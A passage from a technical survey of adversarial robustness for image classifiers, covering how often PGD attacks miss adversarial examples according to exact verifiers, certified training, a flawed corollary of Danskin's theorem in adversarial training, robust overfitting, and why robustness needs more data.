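which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of all the clauses. Asking whether this sum can equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't set a specific limit on the size of network that can be verified. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Soon afterwards, Tjeng and colleagues handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, and their verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. On average, only 1,906 of that network's ReLUs were unstable. A much smaller MNIST network had an average of 55 unstable ReLUs, enough for about $4\times10^{16}$ branches, but the solver explored 87 on average and none for at least half of the images.

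Training affects the difficulty of exact verification at least as much as network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units. The one trained to have a good certificate had 121 unstable units and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the PGD-trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds.

Plain PGD training can make even a small network almost impossible to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained a small MNIST network against PGD at radius 0.1. It had about 95% accuracy under PGD, but with an hour per image the verifier proved only 19 of the first 100 images safe. They then changed the training. They penalized large weights, removed tiny weights and units that hardly ever switched, and added the term

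$$-\tanh(1+l\,u)$$

for each unit, which is low when $l$ and $u$ have the same sign and the unit is therefore stable. The share of images proven safe rose to 94.33%, at half a second of solving time per image. Most of the PGD-trained networks with nearly exact results are therefore ones that researchers deliberately made easy to verify.

### Exact distances on a very small network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to measure how much larger a gradient attack's perturbations were than the smallest possible ones. They trained two versions of an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, one with ordinary training and one with PGD training. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong classes, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network predict that class. They started each search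 from an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used the verifier to narrow down the minimum to within 0.001.

The verifier finished 81 of its 90 searches in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the PGD-trained version. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.211 in size, and the true minimum averaged 0.193. The verifier improved on the attack by 11.6% when averaged over the individual cases. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for the universality conjecture.

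The support is indirect, because the attack tested minimizes distance and is not PGD, but the result gives a sense of scale. If an attack's perturbations were about 12% larger than necessary, the accuracy measured at radius 0.3 would be roughly the network's true accuracy at 0.27. The size of the error in measured accuracy depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example between those two distances.

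The averages also obscure many cases where the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Starting gradient descent from a random nearby point didn't help much, but gradient descent did find the true minimum after a small step towards it. Mądry and colleagues had acknowledged that there might be maxima that gradient methods rarely reach, and these cases, from a PGD-trained network, are a close parallel.

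The experiment is more encouraging about the defence. On the 35 cases that finished for both versions, PGD training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these distances are exact, PGD training must have removed nearby adversarial examples rather than just hidden them. The attack also missed the exact minimum by about the same amount on both versions (12.3% and 11.2%), so there was no sign that PGD training had masked the gradients. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the PGD-trained version had the closer adversarial example.

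### Missed examples and undecided images

To find out how often PGD itself misses an error, one needs a verifier's results on a whole test set. With a time limit, the verifier sorts images into those it proves safe, those for which it has an adversarial example, and those it leaves undecided. The share of images on which PGD missed a real adversarial example then lies within these limits:

$$\text{PGD accuracy} - \text{proven} - \text{undecided} \ \le\ \text{missed}\ \le\ \text{PGD accuracy} - \text{proven}.$$

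The following figures are for PGD-trained networks, all but the first with the same small convolutional architecture. The verifier had 20 minutes per image in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues and two minutes in those of Xiao and colleagues:

| Network and radius | Accuracy under PGD | Proven safe | Undecided | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, two hidden layers (Tjeng) | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0 | 0.71% |
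| MNIST, 0.1 (Tjeng) | 95.90% | 92.79% | 3.00% | 0.11–3.11% |
| MNIST, 0.1 (Xiao) | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 0.75–0.80% |
| MNIST, 0.2 (Xiao) | 93.14% | 89.79% | 0.19% | 3.16–3.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (Xiao) | 92.05% | 80.68% | 1.02% | 10.35–11.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Xiao) | 49.92% | 45.93% | 1.86% | 2.13–3.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Xiao) | 26.78% | 20.27% | 2.47% | 4.04–6.51% |

On the first network, the verifier determined whether each image had an adversarial example, so the result is exact. PGD missed adversarial examples for 71 of the 10,000 images, or about one in 128 of those it had failed to break. At this radius, PGD approximated the exact result very well.

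At radius 0.3, PGD overestimated the accuracy of that MNIST network by more than ten points. In the MNIST contest, later attacks improved on PGD by only 1.6 points, but PGD ran there for 100 steps with 50 restarts, whereas Xiao and colleagues used 40 steps. When Mądry and colleagues went from 40 steps with one start to 100 steps with 20 starts, the accuracy of their own MNIST network fell by 3.9 points, so a longer attack would probably have found some of the adversarial examples that Xiao and colleagues' attack missed.

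The stability term used in training might also have made PGD worse, since it pushes units to stay on or off. But Xiao and colleagues also report a network trained without the term at the same radius, and PGD missed between 7.81% and 13.65% of images on that network. That range includes the figure for the network trained with the term, so the results don't show that the term made PGD worse.

PGD also gets less reliable at larger radii on networks that weren't trained against it, where adaptation to PGD during training can't be the cause. Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to have a good certificate at a different radius. PGD missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of images at radius 0.1, 1.14% at 0.2, 3.09% at 0.3 and 9.76% at 0.4.

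Tjeng and colleagues then looked at which examples PGD missed on these networks. With a single random start, PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was much nearer to the original image than the radius $\varepsilon$, and its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached $\varepsilon$. Many of the missed images are borderline cases that would be safe at a slightly smaller radius. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the radius, so that it looks robust under PGD but is still vulnerable.

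Images that the verifier leaves undecided should be counted separately, because they are easily mistaken for PGD's failures. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained without the stability term had 31.28% accuracy under PGD, but the verifier proved only 7.09% of images safe. This 24-point gap doesn't establish that PGD missed an adversarial example for any image, because the verifier ran out of time on 26.37% of images and found adversarial examples for fewer images than PGD did.

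A verifier reads the network's weights, as the interval attacks in the MNIST contest did. The cases where it proves that PGD missed an adversarial example are therefore evidence against the claim about security, but not against the universality conjecture.

### From small verified networks to large ones

The largest PGD-trained networks in these experiments are the six-layer ones that Xiao and colleagues tested on 1,000 images each. The MNIST version has 48,064 units, and the CIFAR-10 contest network is much larger. Verifying the MNIST version quickly gets harder as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier decided every image and proved 95.60% of them safe. At 0.3, it proved 59.60% safe and left 24.1% undecided.

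Verifiers have continued to develop since then, and the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares them every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organizers ran the tools on equally priced hardware, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final tests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition in Lisbon again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem each could handle.

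Working out how often PGD misses errors requires PGD's accuracy on a network and the verifier's counts of proven, broken and undecided images for that network. A verifier's rank in such a competition isn't enough. Faster verifiers could shrink the undecided shares in the table above, but they can't lower the minimum number of misses, because an adversarial example remains valid once found.

Carlini and colleagues argue that results on small networks are informative about larger ones because a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too. If so, a proof that PGD training works on a small network is some evidence that it works in general. This reasoning is plausible for broad failures such as that of FGSM training, which also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer. It is weaker for failures that might appear only with more layers, more classes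 or colour images.

The finding that carries over best to large networks is that PGD training can remove adversarial examples, but PGD can miss some of those that remain. The rate of misses doesn't carry over. Its proven minimum ranges from 0.11% to 10.35% of images among the small networks in the table, so no single correction applies to a large network's accuracy under PGD. Most of these small networks were also trained to have few unstable units, unlike the large networks on the leaderboards.

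### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Another way to get proofs is certified training. It replaces the loss that PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with an upper bound that an incomplete verifier computes. If the upper bound is low, the worst-case loss must be low too.

*Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (Wong, 2020) explains that certified training takes more computation than ordinary training and constrains the network heavily, which can lower its accuracy. Adversarial training is faster and typically does better against actual attacks.

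Certificates also tend to be loose on networks that weren't trained for them. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified distance in $\ell_\infty$ was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Certificates also transfer poorly between certified training methods. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which one method's certificate proved less than 10% robust accuracy on a network trained with another method.

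At a radius of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the 2018 comparison by Xiao and colleagues was 35.20%, for a network by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev. It had 54.20% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.00% under PGD. (The radius was slightly smaller, at 7.65/255, and the test covered only 500 images.) The PGD-trained contest network from the same period has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. It would be wrong to read the difference of 8.84 points as the share of images on which attacks miss something. Call the PGD-trained network $P$ and the certified one $C$. Then

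$$\begin{aligned}\text{attacked}(P)-\text{certified}(C) = {}&[\text{attacked}(P)-\text{true}(P)]\\ &+[\text{true}(P)-\text{true}(C)]\\ &+[\text{true}(C)-\text{certified}(C)].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is real vulnerability that the attacks failed to find, the second is the robustness lost by training for provability, and the third is the looseness of the proof. We know only their total. Since network $C$ has 40.00% accuracy under PGD, the third bracket can't exceed 4.80 points, which leaves at least 4.04 points for the other two together. These figures don't show how those points divide between the two. Certified training could account for all of them, or the contest network could have many undiscovered adversarial examples and be less robust than the certified one.

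The current leader on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but part of the difference between that and a certified score from 2018 would come from years of progress in training.

### Certificates that are accurate only to first order

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an estimate of robust accuracy that is quick to compute even for large networks. The paper considers an attacker who has a single perturbation budget for the whole dataset and may perturb some images more than others. The usual attacker, with the same radius for every image, is a special case.

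For that case in $\ell_\infty$, let $\Upsilon$ be the sum of the absolute gradient entries, averaged over the images. FGSM's linear approximation then predicts that an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ raises the average loss by $\varepsilon\Upsilon$. Let $V$ be the average loss on all unaltered images and $W$ the average loss on those that the network already misclassifies. Combining two of their theorems gives

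$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}} \ \ge\ 1-\frac{\varepsilon\,\Upsilon}{W-V}+o(\varepsilon).$$

An attacker must raise the loss by a certain amount to cause each new error, so a limited total rise can produce only a limited number of errors. With 90% ordinary accuracy, $W=2$, $V=0.4$ and $\Upsilon=20$, the formula without its last term gives 78.8% at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 54.7% at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

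The last term, $o(\varepsilon)$, is an error that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ as the radius goes to zero. The theorem doesn't limit its size at any particular radius, so the network's true accuracy at 8/255 could be below 54.7%. Bai and colleagues call their bounds "asymptotically certified", but at a fixed radius they are estimates, not certificates that prove robustness for each image. Bai and colleagues also assume that attacks rarely succeed when $\varepsilon$ is small, which is part of what a robustness test is meant to check.

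Like FGSM, the formula uses only gradients at unaltered images, so both are unreliable on networks whose loss curves sharply within the perturbation set. A complete verifier doesn't depend on those gradients, but it may never finish on large PGD-trained networks.

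## From solving the attack problem to a robust network

Attacks and verifiers test a network after training. The case for PGD training also requires that updating the weights on PGD's perturbations lowers the true worst-case loss, and that robustness on the training images carries over to new images. Both can fail even if the attack finds the exact maximum loss every time.

### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

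PGD training holds the perturbation fixed while it computes the gradient for the weights. But the worst perturbation changes as the weights change, so it isn't obvious that this gradient is the right one for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justify using it in an appendix, with a theorem Danskin proved in the 1960s.

For a single image, write $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ be the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that $S$ is compact, that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$, and that this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If the weights start to move from $\theta$ in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

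$$\phi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

When only one perturbation maximizes the loss, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. An attack that finds this perturbation therefore gives training the correct gradient.

Corollary A.2 in the same appendix drops the condition that there is only one. Take any maximizer $\bar\delta$ and let $v = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$. The corollary states that if $v$ is not zero, then $-v$ is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along $-v$ lowers the worst-case loss. The proof puts $h = v$ into the theorem:

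$$\phi'(\theta;v) \ge v^\top v = \|v\|_2^2 > 0.$$

This is correct, but it shows only that the loss rises along $+v$. For a differentiable function the loss would then have to fall along $-v$. The maximum of several functions can have a kink, though, and at a kink it may rise both ways. For the direction that training actually takes, the theorem gives

$$\phi'(\theta;-v) = -\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} v^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta) \ge -\|v\|_2^2,$$

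and this lower bound leaves room for a positive rate. The rate is negative exactly when $v$ has a positive inner product with the weight gradient at every maximizer.

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies the same one-point argument to the lowest loss in a perturbation set. The argument is valid there because lowering any one of the tied functions lowers their minimum, whereas lowering their maximum requires lowering all of them.

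Cevher's lecture slides *Mathematics of Data* (2023) give a simple counterexample to the corollary. The model has a single weight $x$, the perturbation $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is $x\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x=0$, every $\delta$ maximizes the loss. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so the corollary implies that decreasing $x$ lowers $|x|$, which is false. This example is harmless for training because $x=0$ is already the best possible weight.

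### Two perturbations with the same loss

A more worrying case is one where a better direction exists and training doesn't take it. Suppose that two perturbations tie for the highest loss and that their weight gradients are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-0.5, 1)$. The table gives the rate at which each loss changes when the weights start to move:

| Direction | Loss at first perturbation | Loss at second perturbation | Worst-case loss |
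|---|---|---|---|
| $-a$ | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| $-b$ | +0.5 | −1.25 | +0.5 |
| $-(0.31, 0.46)$ | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

If the attack returns the first perturbation, training moves along $-a$. The loss at that perturbation falls, but the loss at the other rises at a rate of 0.5 and becomes the new worst case. Training on the second perturbation fails in the same way. A lower learning rate only makes the increase smaller.

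The direction in the last row comes from the shortest vector on the line segment between $a$ and $b$, which is $0.54a + 0.46b$. It has the same inner product, 0.31, with both gradients, so moving against it lowers both losses.

Exact ties are rare, and the corollary holds at almost every setting of the weights. Danskin's theorem also implies that $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable at almost every setting. Wherever $\phi$ is differentiable, all the maximizers have the same weight gradient, so the corollary holds there.

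But training takes steps of finite length, so near-ties cause the same problem. Suppose the first loss in the example exceeds the second by 0.01. There is then only one maximizer, and $-a$ is a descent direction. If we measure both losses from the second loss's starting value, a step of length $t$ changes the first to $0.01 - t$ and the second to $0.5t$. Any step longer than 0.02 therefore increases the worst-case loss.

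In the restart experiments, PGD's runs ended on distant peaks with almost the same loss, which suggests that near-ties are common. Training on one of those peaks may therefore not lower all the others.

### Why the loss falls anyway

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps between the theorem and their networks. One is that rectified linear units and max-pooling make the loss non-differentiable at some weights. They argue that the set of such weights has measure zero, so training should never land on them.

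The other gap is that PGD finds local maxima rather than global ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* considers a subset $S'$ of the perturbation set in which PGD's local maximum is the highest point, and applies Danskin's theorem to an attacker restricted to $S'$. The update then lowers the loss at that adversarial example.

This second reply proves very little. If $S'$ contains only the perturbation that the attack found, the argument works for any attack, including random noise and FGSM. FGSM training reduced the loss at FGSM perturbations but left the network with no resistance to PGD.

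*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is stricter about what Danskin's theorem requires. For networks with non-smooth parts, it uses a general version of the theorem that needs at least one truly optimal perturbation. A suboptimal one can give a zero gradient and stop training. For example, if the loss is $\max(0, \theta\delta)$ with $\theta > 0$ and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is $\theta$, at $\delta = 1$. An attack that starts at a negative $\delta$ stays there because the loss is flat at zero. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero there, while the gradient of the worst-case loss is 1.

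The better defence of the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy on PGD's training examples for both datasets and found that it fell steadily. They took this as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem, but a weakening attack could produce the same curve. The exact distances that Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed are firmer evidence because they show that PGD training pushed adversarial examples further away on one very small network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* similarly says that the theorem does not strictly apply but that training seems to work against the kind of perturbation used in training.

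In the two-perturbation example, a bad step exposes the perturbation needed to correct it, which suggests one reason why training can succeed without the corollary. A step of length $\eta$ along $-a$ raises the worst-case loss by $0.5\eta$, but it also makes the second perturbation the only maximizer, so a good attack will find it. The next update then moves the weights by $-\eta b$. After both steps, the first loss is $0.5\eta$ below its starting value and the second is $0.75\eta$ below.

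This happens more generally if the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier with cross-entropy. Cevher's slides include a version of the theorem for that case, in which the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. Subgradient methods can reach the minimum even though single steps sometimes increase that loss. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so this is only a plausible explanation there.

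### A corrected direction

The false corollary went largely unchallenged until Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample. They show that the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Their replacement, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the main step. Given $M$ adversarial examples with weight gradients $v_1,\dots,v_M$, DDi looks for the combination

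$$\sum_{i=1}^M \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^M \alpha_i = 1,$$

that gives the steepest descent. In the example above, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the average and spread of the current batch. PGD training still did better on the usual kind of network, which has rectified linear units and batch normalization. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this.

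Part of the difficulty may be that batch normalization doesn't fit the theorem's setting. During training it makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the worst-case loss is no longer a sum of separate maxima. We can then conclude little about either method from the theorem, and we can't tell from the result whether the missing descent guarantee matters.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Latorre Gomez calls DDi the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. It is correct if it is given the perturbations that maximize the loss, but in practice it works with a finite set of perturbations from an attack and can't correct for one that the attack never finds. It also has to compute several perturbations where PGD training computes one. Cevher, one of DDi's designers, concedes in his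 slides that PGD training's lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

### Training that never settles

Even exact attacks on a linear classifier don't guarantee that training converges. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) treats adversarial training as a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last move. In a simple linear version of this game, their choices may never converge, even though a robust solution exists.

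For example, suppose an input has two features. When multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), the first feature averages 1 and the second averages 0.1. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.3, and the defender gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. The defender wants a large average margin, where the margin is the label times the weighted sum of the features.

1. The defender starts with the weights (1, 1). The attacker lowers both features, to 0.7 and −0.2, and the margin is 0.5.
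2. The defender retrains on the shifted data. The second feature now seems to point the other way, so the best weights are (1, −1).
3. The attacker lowers the first feature to 0.7 again and raises the second to 0.4. The margin is 0.3.
4. The defender retrains, returns to (1, 1), and the cycle starts again.

The best weights are (1, 0), which give a margin of 0.7 against every allowed attack. The defender never reaches them because after each attack the second feature looks useful. This feature is non-robust, meaning that it helps on unaltered data but the attacker can reverse it.

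The paper calls the stable outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It proves that all equilibria in its linear game use the same classifier, and it proposes a different procedure, optimal adversarial training, to find that classifier. Standard adversarial training also failed to converge in the paper's experiments.

The cycle above depends on the defender retraining completely before the next attack. PGD training instead takes one small step per attack. In the example, small steps would keep the second weight moving back and forth close to zero. This is a much milder problem, and lowering the learning rate narrows the range of movement. It is hard to say how far this carries over to deep networks, since the existing theory covers only simple models.

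The updates are noisy in deep networks too. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training has larger weight gradients than ordinary training, and that they vary more between batches. This slows the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, because its convergence speed depends heavily on that variance. The paper proposes limiting how much each image contributes to the batch's average gradient. The result fits the earlier finding by Liu, Salzmann and colleagues that the training gradient can jump when the worst perturbation moves.

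### How low the loss can go

Mądry and colleagues point out that solving the min-max problem gives a robust classifier only if the final adversarial loss is small, and the loss can fall during training but still level off too high. They found that its final value depends strongly on the size of the network. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

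Their explanation is geometric. A simple boundary may separate the images but still cut through the perturbation sets around them, and a boundary that avoids all of these sets has to be more complicated.

Making the network larger improved accuracy much less on new images attacked with PGD than on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, making a residual network's layers ten times as wide raised accuracy on unaltered test images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

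### From training images to new ones

A low adversarial loss on the training images does not guarantee a low loss on any other image. For example, a classifier could store its training set, return a stored image's label for any input within $\varepsilon$ of that image, and answer "cat" for every other input. If no two perturbation sets with different labels overlap, this classifier is perfectly robust on the training images, and a verifier could prove it. But nearly all new CIFAR-10 photographs lie further than $\varepsilon$ from every stored image, so it would classify only about 10% of them correctly.

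Ruling this out takes an argument about generalization, and the universality conjecture doesn't supply one. Nor does the min-max objective, which averages over the whole data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training can only minimize the average over a sample:

$$\hat\rho(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

Because training chooses $\theta$ to make $\hat\rho$ small on exactly these $n$ images, $\hat\rho(\theta)$ can be far below $\rho(\theta)$.

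Test images don't have this problem, as long as nobody uses them to choose the weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, accuracy under a given attack on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of accuracy under that attack on the whole distribution, with 95% confidence. Researchers measure the robust accuracies they report for CIFAR-10 this way, so those figures already reflect any loss of robustness between training images and new ones.

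Poor generalization is therefore a different failure from gradient masking. It leaves a network with more adversarial examples, but PGD can still find them, so running the attack on test images will reveal the problem.

### Robust overfitting

Accuracy under PGD turned out to be much lower on test images than on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that accuracy under PGD on test images peaks soon after the first large cut in the learning rate and then declines, while it keeps rising on training images. They called this robust overfitting. It differs from the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training, in which accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images as well.

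Cevher's slides give figures for CIFAR-10 that compare the best checkpoint of each run with the last one. They cover PGD training, its variant TRADES, and training on the perturbations that BETA finds by searching for each wrong class. The last column takes the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks in his comparison:

| Training | Unaltered images, best and last | 10-step PGD, best and last | Lowest under any attack, best and last |
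|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71%, 83.21% | 46.74%, 39.90% | 43.64%, 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64%, 81.42% | 47.85%, 42.31% | 43.34%, 40.97% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37%, 85.30% | 45.67%, 45.39% | 44.32%, 44.12% |

Training the PGD network to the end cost 6.8 points of accuracy under PGD but only half a point on unaltered images, so someone who watched only ordinary accuracy would have missed the decline. The lowest accuracies fell by 4.2 points. (One of the figures is odd. A self-adjusting version of PGD left the last PGD-trained checkpoint with 42.62% accuracy, almost three points more than plain 10-step PGD did. An attack meant to be stronger should not do worse, so that run is a poor guide to the size of the decline.)

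The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training with early stopping matched almost all the gains over PGD training reported for newer methods. Some of those methods may have looked better mainly because of when their training ended. The checkpoint should be chosen using held-out images, because choosing it on the test set slightly inflates the reported accuracy. Choosing it by accuracy under PGD alone favours checkpoints on which PGD happens to do badly.

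Because of robust overfitting, the adversarial training loss that Mądry and colleagues offered as evidence can fall while the network becomes less robust on new images. Their CIFAR-10 loss drops sharply where they reduced the learning rate, and Rice and colleagues saw test robustness peak and then decline at such reductions.

The decline has no settled explanation. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes it to a shift in the game between trainer and attacker. It argues that once the learning rate drops, the trainer can memorize non-robust features of the training images, which don't help on other images. It connects this with the linear game above, where the trainer also uses non-robust features. Robey and colleagues instead blame the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors. BETA's figures in the table fit their account, but at the best checkpoints BETA was hardly more robust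 than PGD training with early stopping.

The optimizer may also contribute. Many networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to find certain ones. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that, for robustness, this tendency should suit the perturbation set, so that training separates the classes by a wide margin in the attacker's norm. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't do this, and the paper argues from generalization bounds that the resulting networks perform much worse on new inputs.

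### Why robustness needs more data

Some of the gap would remain under any training method, because robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple model of the data. Each input has $d$ features, and

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z,$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1, every entry of $\mu$ is +1 or −1, and $z$ is random noise with variance 1 in each feature. The learner doesn't know $\mu$ and estimates it by averaging $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples. It then classifies a new input by the sign of $w^\top x$, where $w$ is the estimate.

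With $d = 3072$, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and $\sigma = 5.2$, each entry of $w$ based on one example is mostly noise. But the noise partly cancels when the classifier adds up 3,072 features, so a single example is enough for about 98% accuracy. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. Errors in the weights don't cancel in this sum, because the attacker can exploit each one. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the one-example classifier is about 1% accurate under attack.

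Averaging 25 examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of five and raises accuracy under attack above 99%. A robust classifier already existed, but the learner had too little data to find it. In this model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy even if the noise $\sigma$ grows as $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this growth, up to a logarithmic factor.

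The result depends on the kind of data. If every feature were exactly +1 or −1, a classifier could round each one and undo any perturbation smaller than 1, and robustness would need no extra examples. This may partly explain why PGD training does so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, since most MNIST pixels are black or white and the network learned thresholds. Photographs aren't Gaussian noise around two means, so the model shows that a shortage of data can limit robustness, but we can't use it to calculate how much data CIFAR-10 would need.

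### Extra and synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the original PGD-trained network used only those. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* first trained its network adversarially on a different collection of images, which made it about 11 points more accurate than the original under AutoAttack. The RobustBench leader used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set, and is almost 30 points more accurate than the original.

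More data can't explain the whole rise, because the leading network is also very wide and training recipes improved in the meantime. Still, the rise is what we would expect if a shortage of examples had been limiting robustness. Training uses each of the 300 million images a few times at most, so the network has little opportunity to memorize them.

Synthetic images can help even though the program that generates them has usually learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so the images contain no independent observations. The generator adds assumptions about how images vary, and it supplies many plausible images between the real ones. A classifier trained on them has to be robust over much more of the data distribution than the real photographs cover.

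Even so, robustness remains well below ordinary accuracy. For about one in five test images, the version of the leading network with the MeanSparse component is correct without an attack but wrong under one.

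## Conditions under which PGD is provably close to optimal

PGD provably comes close to the best perturbation on any network that meets certain conditions, whereas tests cover only the networks tested. These conditions are easiest to see for a linear classifier and get harder to satisfy as the loss becomes more curved.

### Linear classifiers

Take a linear classifier with two classes, a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and margin $m(x) = y(w^\top x + b)$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$. In $\ell_\infty$ the attacker sets each pixel separately, and every term is lowest at $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The worst margin is therefore

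$$m(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

For a linear classifier, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so one signed step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image reaches the worst-case corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. PGD reaches the same corner once its steps have moved every pixel by $\varepsilon$. With weights $(3, -1, 2)$, a margin of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst margin is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so the classifier mislabels the image.

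Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the weights gives the distance to the nearest error. Zhao derives this for every $\ell_p$ norm. In the example, the image is safe up to a radius of $0.5/6 = 0.083$ in $\ell_\infty$ and $0.5/\sqrt{14} = 0.134$ in $\ell_2$. With more classes, the formula applies to each score difference separately.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies data that a linear classifier can separate by more than the $\ell_2$ attack radius. It proves that adversarial training on such data turns the weights towards the classifier whose boundary is furthest from the nearest training example. With a suitable radius, the error in the weights' direction shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reducing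 the error to 0.1 takes about 100 steps with adversarial training and about 22,000 with ordinary training.

If the radius is larger than the best possible margin, no linear classifier withstands every attack on the training set. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues proved that at a large enough radius the best linear model gives every input the same answer.

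### One step on a smooth loss

A deep network's loss is not linear, but it may be nearly linear over a short distance. Write $h(\delta)$ for the loss at $x+\delta$ and $g$ for the gradient at the original image. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$:

$$\|\nabla h(\delta)-\nabla h(\delta')\|_2 \le \beta\|\delta-\delta'\|_2.$$

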